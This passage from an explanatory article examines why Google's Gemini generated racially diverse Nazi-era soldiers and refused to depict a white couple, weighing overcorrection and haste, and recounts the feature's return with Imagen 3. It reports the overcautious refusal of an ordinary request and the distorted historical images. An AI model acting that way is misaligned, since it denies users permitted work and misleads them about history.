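The second explanation is that Google clumsily corrected a real bias in image generators. Critics had faulted OpenAI's tools for showing mostly white people in professional roles and Black people in stereotyped ones. According to GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history*, Google tried to include Black doctors "and wound up also including Black Nazis". An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for diversity programs, also rejected the idea that Google was trying to erase white people. It quoted Parmy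 Olson of Bloomberg Opinion, who called the work "a shoddy job overcorrecting on tech that used to skew racist". Google's own account is similar. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024).

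Overcorrection explains the images of German soldiers almost completely. It explains the refusal to show a white couple less well, because a system designed to add variety does not need to refuse requests. Critics of Google's politics have a stronger case there. If the people who decided which requests were sensitive worried mainly about insults to minorities, the model could have learned to treat the word "white" as a warning sign. That would be an unintended bias in Google's choices, but this explanation is a guess, since Google has not described the process.

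A third explanation is haste, which might account for Google's failure to notice the problem but not for what Gemini drew. Albergotti thought the affair showed "how fast Google is moving" under the pressure of the AI race. A writer in City Journal, a conservative magazine, blamed both Google's internal politics and a product "rushed out" before it was ready. Pichai's promise of better launch processes fits this view. But Google had ordered its staff to build image tools in December 2022, which gave them more than a year, and none of these accounts identifies a test that Google skipped to save time. A company can also miss an obvious fault without rushing, if the people checking the product do not think to ask for a white couple.

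### The return of images of people

Google expected to fix the feature quickly. On February 26 Hassabis said he hoped to have it back in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted him more fully as saying "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". In May Pichai still predicted it would return within a few weeks. He said in Bloomberg's *Google's Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024) that Google was retraining the models "from the ground up".

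The feature came back in late August 2024, six months after the pause, with a new image model, Imagen 3. At first it was available only to paying users writing in English. In its announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google cited technical improvements, better sets of test questions, red-teaming and "clear product principles". Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children.

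The six-month delay suggests that the fault was not trivial to fix. Mowshowitz had suspected that he and one engineer could build a decent fix in a day. Their system would use the language model to estimate how often a given kind of person would appear in the requested scene, and add variety only where it fitted. He thought this could be right about 99 percent of the time, but that reaching 99.99 percent would be "incredibly hard". Google may have needed something closer to the higher figure, because any remaining mistake was likely to be posted on X. It may also simply have waited for Imagen 3, in which case the delay is weak evidence of how hard the original fault was to fix.
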